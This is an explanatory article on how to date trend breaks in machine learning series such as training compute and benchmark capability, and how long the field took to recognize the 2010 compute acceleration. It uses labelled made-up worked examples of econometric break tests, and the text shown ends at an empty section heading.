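# Dating breaks in machine learning trends, and how long they took to be recognized

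## What a trend break is, and when it counts as recognized

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of the number of arithmetic operations used to train each of 123 machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022. That number doubled roughly every 21 months until about 2010, and roughly every six months after that. The first widely read measurement of this faster growth came about eight years later, in OpenAI's May 2018 blog post *AI and compute*.

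Researchers track machine learning through long-run records of the size of systems, the computation used to train them, and their test scores. Many of these records grow steadily enough for years that people plan around the rate. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate or level of such a record. Each break has a date when it happened and one or more later dates when people recognized it, and both kinds of date take care to determine.

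### Series, slopes and doubling times

A trend series is a set of measurements of one quantity over time. In machine learning, each point usually stands for one system, placed at its date of publication or release. The values can span a very wide range. For example, the training runs that Sevilla and colleagues collected go from about 30,000 operations in the 1950s to nearly 10^24 in the early 2020s. On an ordinary axis, those numbers would look like a flat line followed by a few dots at the right-hand edge. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM.

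Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the line is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. A quantity that starts at C and grows with slope s reaches C × 10^(st) after t years. It doubles when 10^(st) = 2, so the doubling time is about 0.301/s years. A slope of 0.2 OOMs per year means doubling every 18 months, and a slope of 0.6 means doubling every six months.

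Rounding a slope can noticeably change the growth rate it implies. Sevilla and colleagues report slopes of 0.2 and 0.6 for the periods before and after 2010, but they also report doubling times of 21.3 and 5.7 months, which correspond to slopes of about 0.17 and 0.63. Other writers prefer a yearly growth factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI systems, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. That is 0.64 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months, which is nearly the same as the post-2010 trend Sevilla and colleagues found.

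### What the main series measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a system's final training run. It excludes earlier runs that test different settings, because papers often do not report them. Most values are estimates, and Sevilla and colleagues allow for each being off by a factor of two in either direction.

Parameter count is the number of values that training sets in a system. It measures the system's size but doesn't directly measure how much work the training took.

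The other two series concern what systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed human professionals on software tasks lasting from about a second to many hours and ran the models on the same tasks. For each model, they then fitted a curve of success rate against task length and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

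The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, gives each AI model a single capability score estimated from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. A benchmark soon becomes too easy to tell new models apart, so no single one covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes how to combine them. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in C − D, reaching 50% when C equals D. This lets researchers compare models that were never run on the same benchmarks.

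Adding the same constant to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero of the ECI scale is arbitrary. The ECI therefore has no doubling time, and its slope is measured in points per year. It still makes sense to say that the slope doubled, because shifting or stretching the whole scale does not change the ratio between two slopes.

An uneven scale can make a steady trend appear to break. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models improving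 at a constant rate would appear to speed up as they crossed that range and slow down afterward. Training compute does not have this problem, because a tenfold increase means ten times as many operations anywhere on the scale.

### Breaks, gradual acceleration and outliers

A slope break is a lasting change in a series' growth rate. A level break is a one-off jump in its level, after which the old growth rate resumes. Two other patterns can look like breaks. In a gradual acceleration, the growth rate rises continuously, so the change has no single date. An outlier is a single point far from the trend that doesn't affect later points.

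The table shows a made-up series in each version. The entries are exponents of ten, so 11.0 means 10^11, and the undisturbed series grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

| Year | No break | Slope break in year 5 | Level break just after year 5 | Gradual acceleration | Outlier in year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
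| 6 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| 7 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 15 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 13.0 |

With the slope break, growth rises from 0.2 to 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and stays there. With the level break, the series jumps by two OOMs, a factor of 100, and then continues to grow at 0.2 OOM a year. The gradual acceleration follows the curve 10 + 0.04t², whose slope grows by 0.08 every year. The outlier is one system at 100 times the expected value, and a year later the series is back on its old line.

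The slope break, the level break and the gradual acceleration all pass through the same values at years 0, 5 and 10, so measurements from those years alone would not distinguish them. More data points would soon reveal the level break. The other two are harder to separate because over the first ten years they never differ by more than 0.25 OOM, a factor of 1.8, which is less than the possible error in a single estimate of training compute. By year 15, they differ by a factor of 100. A forecast can therefore depend heavily on the choice of shape when the data give little basis for choosing.

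Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight candidate curves on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (roughly, models trained to produce intermediate steps before answering) and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so in this fit there is both a level break and a slope break. But on any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so it is unclear from these data whether there was a sharp break at all.

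Known outliers can still distort a fit. Epoch AI analyzed training compute up to May 2024 for systems that ranked among the ten largest training runs when they came out. It found growth of 4.2 times a year after 2018 when it excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems with unusually large training runs, and 3.3 times a year when it included them.

### The date of a break and the dates of its recognition

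The break date is an estimate of when the break happened, and it always has a margin of error. For training compute, the margin is measured in years. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump between the slow period and the fast one, and their results barely changed when they started the fast period in 2012 instead of 2010. For the ECI, Epoch AI puts the break at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The estimate is a single day because the method tries thousands of candidate days and keeps the one with the best fit.

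A recognition date is a date on which somebody publicly reported the break. Each break has several, because people can report it with very different degrees of precision.

The first hint in print is the earliest published remark that growth seems to have changed. Kwa and colleagues, for example, give a doubling time of seven months for the time horizon in their abstract and add that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". For training compute, people knew about the growth before they had a number for it. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) wrote that AI experiments were already known to use far more computation than before, and credited OpenAI with "initial estimates" of the growth rate.

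The first measurement is the first published estimate of the new growth rate. For training compute, that is OpenAI's post, which gave a doubling time of 3.4 months for the largest training runs since 2012. The post compared this with Moore's law, the two-year doubling seen in computer chips, but did not measure the growth rate of older training runs. An addendum in November 2019 did so, using systems going back to 1959, and found that their training compute had doubled about every two years.

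A first measurement can also be right about the direction of a change but far off on its size. Sevilla and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, compared with OpenAI's 3.4. They attributed the difference to the small number of systems in OpenAI's analysis and to its fitting a single trend where they saw two.

Formal dating is the first analysis to estimate growth before and after a break, with margins of error, and to check how much the break's date could shift. For training compute, the February 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues fits this description best, though they dated the break to 2010 partly from historical evidence about early deep learning rather than from a statistical fit alone.

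A new rate is generally accepted when people use it without arguing for it. This is the vaguest of the dates because no publication marks it, so we can only look for signs. For example, Epoch AI recommended, in its analysis of data up to May 2024, that forecasters use growth of four to five times a year as their baseline.

The recognition lag is the time from the break date to a stated recognition date. Both dates can vary, so a single break has several lags. The lags for training compute, counted from the start of 2010 or 2012, are as follows.

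| Recognition date | Lag from 2010 | Lag from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| First measurement (May 2018) | 8 years | 6 years |
| Measurement of both slopes (November 2019) | 10 years | 8 years |
| Formal dating (February 2022) | 12 years | 10 years |

The longest of these lags is twice the shortest, and people could arrive at either without getting a fact wrong. A claim about how many years the field took to notice a break is therefore hard to assess unless it gives both the date of the break and the date of recognition. Some of the delay is also no one's fault. One year after the slope break in the made-up series, the value is only 0.4 OOM (a factor of 2.5) above the old line, and a single system at that level would be very weak evidence of a break.

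### Why the lag matters for research judgment

OpenAI ended its 2018 post by urging people to get ahead of such trends "rather than belatedly reacting to them", with safety and the malicious use of AI in mind. Reacting late can also harm research judgment, which is the ability of a person or an AI model to predict which research ideas will work or matter. People and models acquire this ability from past results. If the conditions behind those results change and nobody notices, they keep applying lessons that no longer hold.

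A researcher in 2010 might have considered a method that needed a thousand times the training compute then in use, or about ten doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every 21.3 months, the method was almost 18 years away, and it was sensible to work on something else. At the new rate of one every 5.7 months, it was less than five years away.

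## How to estimate a break date and its margin of error

To date a break, an analyst fits the data with one straight line, then with two lines that meet at an unknown date. The estimated break date is the one that gives the best fit. The analyst must then check whether the second line improves the fit by more than chance would, and estimate how far noise could have moved the date.

Economists developed most of the methods for dating a break by studying series such as GDP and productivity. Hansen's 2001 survey, *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists three advances from the previous fifteen years: tests for a break at an unknown date, ways to estimate the date, and tests that distinguish a trend with a break from a series whose random shocks have permanent effects. Researchers can apply all three to machine learning trends, but those series are much shorter than the ones the methods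 were designed for.

### Choosing the models and the scale

An analyst can include every notable system or only frontier models, which beat every earlier model on the measure when they came out. A series of all systems has more points, so chance matters less. But its slope can also change because the mix of systems changed, for example if more small academic models entered the database. A frontier series avoids this problem but leaves out most of the data. When Epoch AI dated the 2024 break in its capabilities index, it started with 149 models and ended up with 17 frontier points.

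Frontier series also depend on how many systems people build. Suppose the sizes of new systems have a standard deviation of one OOM. The largest of five systems will then be about 1.2 OOM above the average, and the largest of fifty about 2.2. If the number of systems built each year grows from five to fifty, the largest will be about ten times bigger, even though the typical system hasn't changed.

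In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI prepared each of its series in four ways to see whether such choices mattered. It used the record-setting models, then only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then the best score available on each day, and then a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next. This last version keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four. However, a daily series turns a few dozen releases into more than a thousand values, and treating those values as independent measurements makes almost any bend look significant.

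The choice of scale matters just as much. A quantity that doubles every year, from 1 in year 0 to 256 in year 8, is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, fitting two lines that meet in year 6 removes 94% of the squared error of a single line, and the later line is twelve times as steep as the earlier one. An analyst who forgot to take logarithms would therefore report a large break in a series whose growth rate never changed. Nguyen and Fithian's results imply that even a logarithmic scale can create a false break in time horizons.

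### Fitting one line, then two

The following made-up series has nine yearly values of training compute, given as exponents of ten above the starting value.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log10 compute | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Growth is 0.2 OOM a year up to year 4 and 0.6 afterward, so the slope triples.

The usual way to fit a straight line is least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS). A residual is the vertical distance between a point and the line, and the RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. For these nine points, the best line has a slope of 0.4 and an RSS of 0.622. Its R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is 0.94.

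Despite the apparently good fit, the line's slope implies a doubling time of nine months, a rate at which the series never grew. By year 12 its forecast would be too low by a factor of 14. R² is a poor guide here because any rising line accounts for most of the variation in a steeply rising series. The residuals are more informative because the data lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as always happens when a single line is fitted to an accelerating series.

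The alternative is a hinge regression:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k)

Here t is time and k is the year of the hinge. The term max(0, t − k) is zero up to year k and then equals the number of years since k. The slope is b before the hinge and b + c after it, and the two lines meet at k. For a known k, this is an ordinary regression with three coefficients. We don't know k, so we fit the regression once for every candidate year and keep the year with the smallest RSS.

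| Hinge year | Slope before | Slope after | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.089 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.244 |

Year 4 fits best, with an RSS of exactly zero because the series has no noise. An error in the break date changes the fitted slopes, and therefore the estimate of how much the trend sped up. In the table, if the hinge is a year early, growth appears to have quadrupled, and if it is a year late, growth appears to have risen by a factor of 2.5.

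The candidates exclude years near either end of the data. A hinge in year 7 would leave only one later point to define the new slope, so the new line could always fit that point exactly. The manual for *estat sbsingle*, a Stata command that searches for breaks, calls this exclusion trimming and cites a recommendation to drop 15% of the sample at each end unless there is reason to choose another figure. Epoch AI dropped 10% at each end and tried 5,000 dates in between.

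The two lines also have to be fitted together. Epoch AI first fitted them separately, then shifted the later line until it met the earlier one, which made the later line fit worse than it could. After a reader pointed this out, Epoch AI fitted the lines together, and its estimated break date moved by one day.

### How far noise can move the date

Real estimates of training compute have errors. Sevilla and colleagues allow for an uncertainty of roughly 0.3 OOM, or about a factor of two, in a single estimate. If each of the nine values has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, the expected squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 per point and 0.81 in total. Moving the hinge from year 4 to year 3 in the noise-free series raises the RSS by only 0.089, about a ninth of that total.

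Noise therefore often changes which year fits best. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a hinge in year 3 fits better than one in year 4 in about three out of ten noisy versions of the series. The same is true of year 5. The standard error of the estimated date is about 1.3 years, so a 90% interval runs from about year 2 to year 6, which is the whole range of candidates. These data would often be enough to show that growth had sped up, but not in which year.

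The margin of error in a break date is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the change in slope. Halving the margin takes about four times as many data points per year. The same quantities determine the minimum detection time, which is how long one has to wait after a break before it can be detected.

A noise level of 0.3 OOM is also too low for most compute series. It covers errors in the estimates but not the differences in size between systems released in the same year, which can span several orders of magnitude and add to the scatter around the line.

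### Testing a date chosen from the data

A hinge never fits worse than a single line, because setting c to zero gives the single line back. So some improvement is guaranteed, and the question is whether it is larger than noise would produce. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out the classic test, which compares the RSS of the two models:

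F = [(RSS of one line − RSS with the break) / q] / [RSS with the break / (n − m)]

Here n is the number of points, m is the number of coefficients in the model with the break, and q is how many of those the break added. The numerator is the improvement per added coefficient, and the denominator estimates the noise. With one added coefficient and plenty of data, F exceeds 3.84 by chance 5% of the time.

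This threshold is correct only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists "know" that growth slowed after it because they saw the slowdown, so a Chow test at 1974 cannot confirm a change. Looking at a plot and testing the date that looks most like a break has the same effect as testing every date and reporting only the best result.

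Suppose growth in the nine-point example had been steady, with noise of a known size. A test at one year chosen in advance would give a false alarm 5% of the time. Choosing the best of the five candidate years and then applying the same threshold would give a false alarm more than 10% of the time. The increase would be larger if hinges in neighbouring years were less alike.

The obvious remedy is to calculate F for every candidate date, take the largest, and compare it with a higher threshold. According to Hansen, Quandt proposed this statistic in 1960, but few people used it because nobody knew how large it would get by chance. The usual theory did not help, since the break date exists only if there is a break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out the distribution and published a table of thresholds. After a colleague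 found an error in the table, Andrews recalculated it in a corrigendum with the same title (2003).

The thresholds rise with the range of dates searched. For one coefficient, the 5% threshold is 3.79 when only the midpoint of the sample is tested, almost the same as for a fixed date. It is 8.68 for a search over the middle 70% of the sample and 9.71 for the middle 90%. If two coefficients can change, such as the level and the slope, the threshold for the middle 70% is 11.72. With one coefficient, chance alone produces a value of 7.12 or higher in one in ten searches of the middle 70%, compared with fewer than one in a hundred tests at a fixed date.

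This table is a rough guide for machine learning trends. It assumes that the explanatory variables have no trend, but in a trend series the explanatory variable is time itself. Hansen (1992) warns that a different theory applies in that case. The table also assumes a large sample, and Hansen (2012) says in a lecture, *Structural Breaks*, that the test finds breaks far too often in small samples.

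The lecture recommends a simulation instead. Each run keeps the dates of the observations, replaces the measured values with random noise of the same size as the residuals, repeats the whole search, and records the largest statistic. After at least a thousand runs, the p-value is the share in which noise produced a statistic at least as large as the real one. Hansen applied this to a forecasting model of US GDP with about 200 quarterly observations. Most economists would call the table's p-value of 0.008 strong evidence of a break, but not the simulation's 0.106. Relying on the table is much riskier for a frontier series with 17 points.

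### What AIC and BIC penalize

Analysts of AI trends more often compare models with an information criterion, which is a score that adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. The two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For least-squares fits to n points, leaving out constants that do not affect the comparison, they are:

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2p

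BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln(n)

A lower score is better, and p is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data. A single line has two, a and b, while a hinge has four, a, b, c and the date k. The hinge's AIC penalty is therefore 4 points larger than the line's at any sample size. Its BIC penalty is larger by 2·ln(n), which is more than 4 for any sample of eight or more.

The penalties translate into a minimum reduction in RSS.

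| Number of points | Reduction in RSS needed under AIC | Under BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36% | 39% |
| 17 | 21% | 28% |
| 50 | 8% | 14% |
| 123 | 3% | 8% |

In a series of 17 points, adding a hinge that cuts the RSS by a quarter would improve the AIC but worsen the BIC. In a series of 123 points, the number that Sevilla and colleagues collected, it would improve both by a wide margin.

Raising e to half the difference between two models' scores gives a ratio in favour of the lower-scoring model. An AIC difference of 4, for example, gives about 7 to 1. For BIC, this ratio approximates a Bayes factor, the factor by which the data should shift the odds between the two models.

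Neither score fully accounts for the search over dates. Both count k as one more ordinary coefficient, but as with the Chow test, k has no meaning if there is no break, so the usual justification for the penalty doesn't hold. Both formulas also assume independent errors. The scores rank only the candidate models, so if those are one line and one hinge, the hinge can win by a wide margin even when the true trend is a smooth curve.

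Another approach is to compare curves by how well they forecast. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fit each curve to the earliest data, predicted the later points, added one observation, and repeated. It then ranked the curves by their average error up to six months ahead. A curve with too many coefficients tends to follow the noise in the early data and predict badly, so this method penalizes complexity without a formula. To see how fragile the ranking was, Epoch AI also removed single observations or blocks of data, and it kept any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. It calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

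### More than one break

A long series can change its growth rate more than once. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extended the method to any number of breaks at unknown dates. As before, the method tries every way of cutting the series into segments, fits each segment, and keeps the cuts with the smallest total RSS.

There are 156,849 ways to place three breaks in a hundred observations, but all of them combine segments from the same 5,050 runs of consecutive observations. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, describe an algorithm that uses this. It calculates the RSS of each run once, finds the best single cut for every stretch that starts at the first observation, and uses those results to find the best two cuts, then three, and so on. This works because each segment is fitted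 independently. Hinge lines have to meet, so the best fit for one segment depends on its neighbours, and the algorithm does not directly apply. With a few dozen frontier models, though, a computer can try every pair of dates.

Adding breaks always reduces the RSS, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Bai and Perron's 1995 working paper tests a model with a given number of breaks against a model with one more, and continues until the extra break is no longer significant. It also requires a minimum number of observations in each segment, because a segment with as many coefficients as points fits perfectly whatever the data.

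A simpler way to date several breaks in a long series is to search for them one at a time. If there are two breaks and the model allows only one, the best single date tends to land on one of the two. The analyst can split the series there, search each part, and then re-estimate the first date. But every split leaves less data for the next search. Cutting 17 points into three segments leaves five or six in each, which is barely enough to estimate a slope, let alone establish that it changed.

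### Putting a margin on the date

The RSS table gives a first impression of how uncertain the break date is. If the RSS has a sharp minimum, the data identify the date well, but if the minimum is flat, many dates fit about equally well. In Hansen's lecture, the best date for a break in the GDP forecasting model was the end of 1980, but the minimum was so shallow that it was consistent with a weak break or none. His other example, the size of GDP's fluctuations, which fell by about two-thirds, showed a clear V with its lowest point in 1983.

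To calculate an interval for the break date, most analysts use a bootstrap. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. They then repeat the whole procedure on the new dataset, including the selection of frontier models, to get a new estimate of the date. They do this a few thousand times, and the range containing the middle 90% of the estimated dates is the 90% interval. Repeating the selection matters because the frontier also depends on chance. If a record-setting model is missing from a new dataset, models that were just behind it become frontier models.

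The bootstrap is weaker in short series because a resample of nine points contains, on average, only about six different ones, which is few for a model with four unknowns. The distribution of dates is also often lopsided or has several peaks, so a "plus or minus" figure can mislead. For example, Epoch AI's interval for the 2024 break extends almost 13 months before the best estimate but only about four months after it.

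A bootstrap of the date also assumes that there was a break. Every resample returns a best date, even if the underlying series is a straight line, so an analyst needs a separate test for whether a break occurred, as well as the interval for its date. Resampling whole models also doesn't add the error in each model's measured value. To include that error, one can replace each value in each repetition with a random draw from its own range of uncertainty.

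Economists also have formulas for the interval, including one from Bai (1997) that Hansen's lecture presents. For a simple jump in level, the 90% margin is about 7.7·(σ/δ)² observations on either side, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and δ is the size of the jump. If the jump is as large as the noise, the margin is almost eight observations each way, and if it is twice as large, the margin is about two. The length of the series does not appear in the formula, because data from long before or after the jump help to estimate the levels but add little information about when it happened. With a slope break, however, every point on either side helps to locate where the two lines cross.

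Elliott and Müller (2007) argued that Bai's intervals are too narrow when breaks are small or moderate. Their alternative tests each date separately and keeps the dates that the data do not rule out. Hansen applied both methods to GDP.

| Break | Best estimate | Bai, 90% | Elliott and Müller, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP forecasting model | End of 1980 | Spring 1979 to spring 1982 | Spring 1981 to spring 2011 |
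| Size of GDP fluctuations | Mid-1983 | Spring to end of 1983 | End of 1980 to end of 1993 |

For the same data, one method gives a three-year interval and the other a thirty-year interval, and the longer one does not contain the best estimate of the break date. Hansen thinks the wide intervals may be too wide and recommends calculating both. When they disagree this much, the sensible conclusion is that the series cannot be used to date the break, even with about 200 observations.

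### How a good fit can give the wrong date

The hardest error to catch is mistaking a gradual acceleration for a break. The curve y = 0.05t² has no break and stays within 0.2 OOM of the nine-point example. Yet fitting it with a hinge in year 4 instead of a straight line reduces the RSS from 0.77 to 0.056, with slopes of 0.19 and 0.61. An analyst would conclude that the growth rate had tripled in year 4.

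More data can show that a fitted break is really part of a smooth curve. If the curve continues to year 12, the best-fitting hinge moves to year 6, because it always sits in the middle of the record. A real break stays at the same date as the series grows. An analyst can check for this by repeating the fit with different start and end dates and seeing whether the break date moves with them. Including smooth curves among the candidates also helps. Epoch AI's eight curves in April 2026 included a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. In its earlier analysis of the capabilities index, Epoch AI had compared only a one-line fit with a two-line fit, and noted that it had left smooth growth for later work.

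A jump in level can also be mistaken for a change in slope, especially near the end of a series. Suppose a series grows steadily at 0.2 OOM a year for nine years, except for a single tenfold jump just after year 6. The best hinge, in year 6, removes three-quarters of the squared error left by a single straight line and gives slopes of 0.22 and 0.75, although growth after the jump is still 0.2. A model that allows both a jump and a new slope would fit perfectly, but only two points follow the jump, and a line can go through any two points. It would take several more years of data to learn whether growth stayed fast after the jump. Meanwhile, a forecast from the hinge would soon be much too high.

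Even when the break is real, sparse early data can leave the old growth rate very uncertain. With five yearly points and noise of 0.3 OOM, the standard error of a slope is about 0.09 OOM a year. With two points it is 0.42, twice the slope of 0.2 being measured. The trend may then appear to speed up or slow down depending on which early systems happen to remain in the database. Early points are also often the least precise, but ordinary least squares gives them the same weight as later ones. In Epoch AI's data, the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is 18 points wide, or more than two years of growth at the rate before the break, while the interval for GPT-5.1 is about three points wide.

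An unusually large training run distorts a frontier series more than a series of all systems, because the frontier series then leaves out every later run that is smaller. If ordinary systems grow by 0.2 OOM a year and a system in year 7 is 100 times above the trend, no ordinary system sets a new record until year 17. The frontier series would appear to have accelerated if it ended in year 8, and to have stalled if it ended in year 16. Analysts can leave such outliers out, but they need to choose the rule before they see how it changes the slope, or they are again picking the result from the data.

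Finally, the calculations above all treat the noise in one year as unrelated to the noise in the next, but shocks may persist. Progress in machine learning accumulates, so a lucky advance in one year usually raises the starting point for the years that follow. Suppose the underlying growth rate is constant, each year's growth varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, and nothing pulls the series back to a fixed line. Over eight years, the average growth rates of the first and second halves would typically differ by about 0.2 OOM a year, which looks just like a slope break on a plot. The last group of tests in Hansen's 2001 survey is meant to distinguish persistent shocks from a real break, but these tests need a long series.

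## The acceleration of training compute around 2010

The 2010 date comes from an argument about the history of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Neither OpenAI's two analyses of training compute nor the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues used the methods described above to date the break.

### Fifteen systems from 2012 onward

In OpenAI's May 2018 post, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 systems. They chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate. The earliest was AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in September 2012. The latest included AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017.

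When a paper described its network fully, they counted the operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, to process one image. Counting the additions doubles that number, and training triples the result because each image requires a backward pass as well as a forward one. Training ran 1.2 million images through the network 90 times, for a total of just under 5 × 10^17 operations.

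When the description was incomplete, Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the number of processors by their peak speed, the share of that speed they expected the run to achieve (usually 33%), and the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. For AlexNet, this method also gives about 5 × 10^17 operations. The two methods often agreed well when both could be used, though Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

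Training compute grew so much that rough estimates were enough to show the acceleration. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, while doubling every two years would have given a factor of seven. Even if the estimate for AlphaGo Zero was three times too high and the one for AlexNet three times too low, compute would still have doubled about every four months between them, compared with the 3.4 months that OpenAI reported.

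But a record that starts in 2012 cannot show when fast growth began. The post's only comparison with earlier years was a remark that machine learning researchers seldom used GPUs before 2012, so any of the 15 results would have been difficult to achieve then.

### Adding the older systems

In November 2019, Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI extended the record back to 1959 by adding about ten older systems. These included the perceptron, an early neural network; NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text; and ALVINN, which learned to steer a vehicle. The training compute of these systems had doubled roughly every two years.

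Many of the old papers left out details of the computers, so Sastry and colleagues aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Even errors of that size have little effect on a trend measured over half a century. If compute doubled every two years from 1959 to 2012, it would grow by eight orders of magnitude, and a tenfold error at one end would change the estimated doubling time by only about three months.

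They also found that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, had little effect on the compute researchers used. They thought the slow trend probably reflected both the compute available and how much people were willing to spend on larger experiments, but cautioned against strong conclusions from so few systems.

The addendum put the boundary between the two eras at 2012, the year the 2018 data happened to start, and reported no test of other years. This placed the years just before 2012 in the older era. Two of the systems in that era set records at recognizing handwritten digits and similar images. They appear to be neural networks that Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland published in 2010 and 2012. Sevilla and colleagues later used the same group's work as evidence that the new era had already begun by then.

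### What the larger dataset established

Sevilla and colleagues had 123 systems, about five times as many as OpenAI. To enter their dataset, a system had to include an explicit learning component, come with experimental results, and advance the state of the art. It also needed at least one of more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or use in a notable setting. They relied on their own judgment for systems from 2020 onward, because recent papers have had little time to collect citations.

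These rules favour work that people still remember. The regression for the slow period includes only 19 systems from before 2010, about one for every three years. The authors also warn that obscure papers are harder to find the older they are. Adding more old and new papers would therefore capture a larger share of small recent experiments than of small early ones.

They then removed systems with unusually little training compute. They compared the logarithm of each system's compute with the average for systems published within a year and a half of it, and dropped any system more than two standard deviations below that average. They count five such systems in the text but mark seven in one of their charts. Many came from fields that were new to machine learning, such as poker and the card game Hanabi, where researchers had not yet scaled up their methods.

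The paper had no matching rule to remove systems with unusually high compute, because it was meant to study the largest training runs. It instead treated the largest systems from late 2015 onward as a separate trend, though others could reasonably choose differently.

They calculated 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples. In each sample, they multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, because two methods of estimating the same training run had differed by about a factor of two. The intervals therefore account for uncertainty from both the choice of systems and the error in each estimate, but not for uncertainty in the date of the break, which was fixed in advance.

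Training compute doubled every 21.3 months between 1952 and 2010, with an interval from 17.0 to 29.3 months. For the 72 ordinary-scale systems in the dataset from 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, with an interval from 4.3 to 9.0. The central estimates imply that the growth rate rose by a factor of 3.7. Even the closest ends of the two intervals, 17.0 months before 2010 and 9.0 after, imply that it almost doubled.

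The second interval is surprisingly wide for so many systems. Elsewhere in the paper, 77 ordinary-scale systems from the same years give a doubling time of 5.6 months with a much narrower interval, 5.1 to 6.2. The wide interval may belong to a shorter period, because the same row of the table shows training compute rising from 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 operations. At a doubling every 5.7 months, compute would reach that level by mid-2015, not 2022. Either interval supports the conclusion that growth sped up.

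Several other checks support the acceleration. Among systems that set a record for training compute, compute doubled every 19.9 months before 2010 (interval 14.4 to 30.4, ten systems) and every 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016 (interval 3.1 to 11.9, seven systems). The intervals again do not overlap.

The speed-up also appeared within individual fields, so it was not just a result of researchers moving from fields with small training runs to fields with large ones. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in computer vision after 2009 and every 4.8 months in language. Only game-playing systems showed no consistent trend.

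Estimates for systems from the 1950s and 1960s may be off by more than a factor of two, since OpenAI hoped only to get the order of magnitude right. Because the record is so long, however, even larger errors would have little effect on the estimated growth rate. A random error of a full order of magnitude in each of 19 estimates, spread evenly over 58 years, would shift the slope by about 0.014 OOM a year, less than a tenth of its value. We therefore know the old growth rate fairly well, even though we know little about when it ended.

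### Why growth sped up

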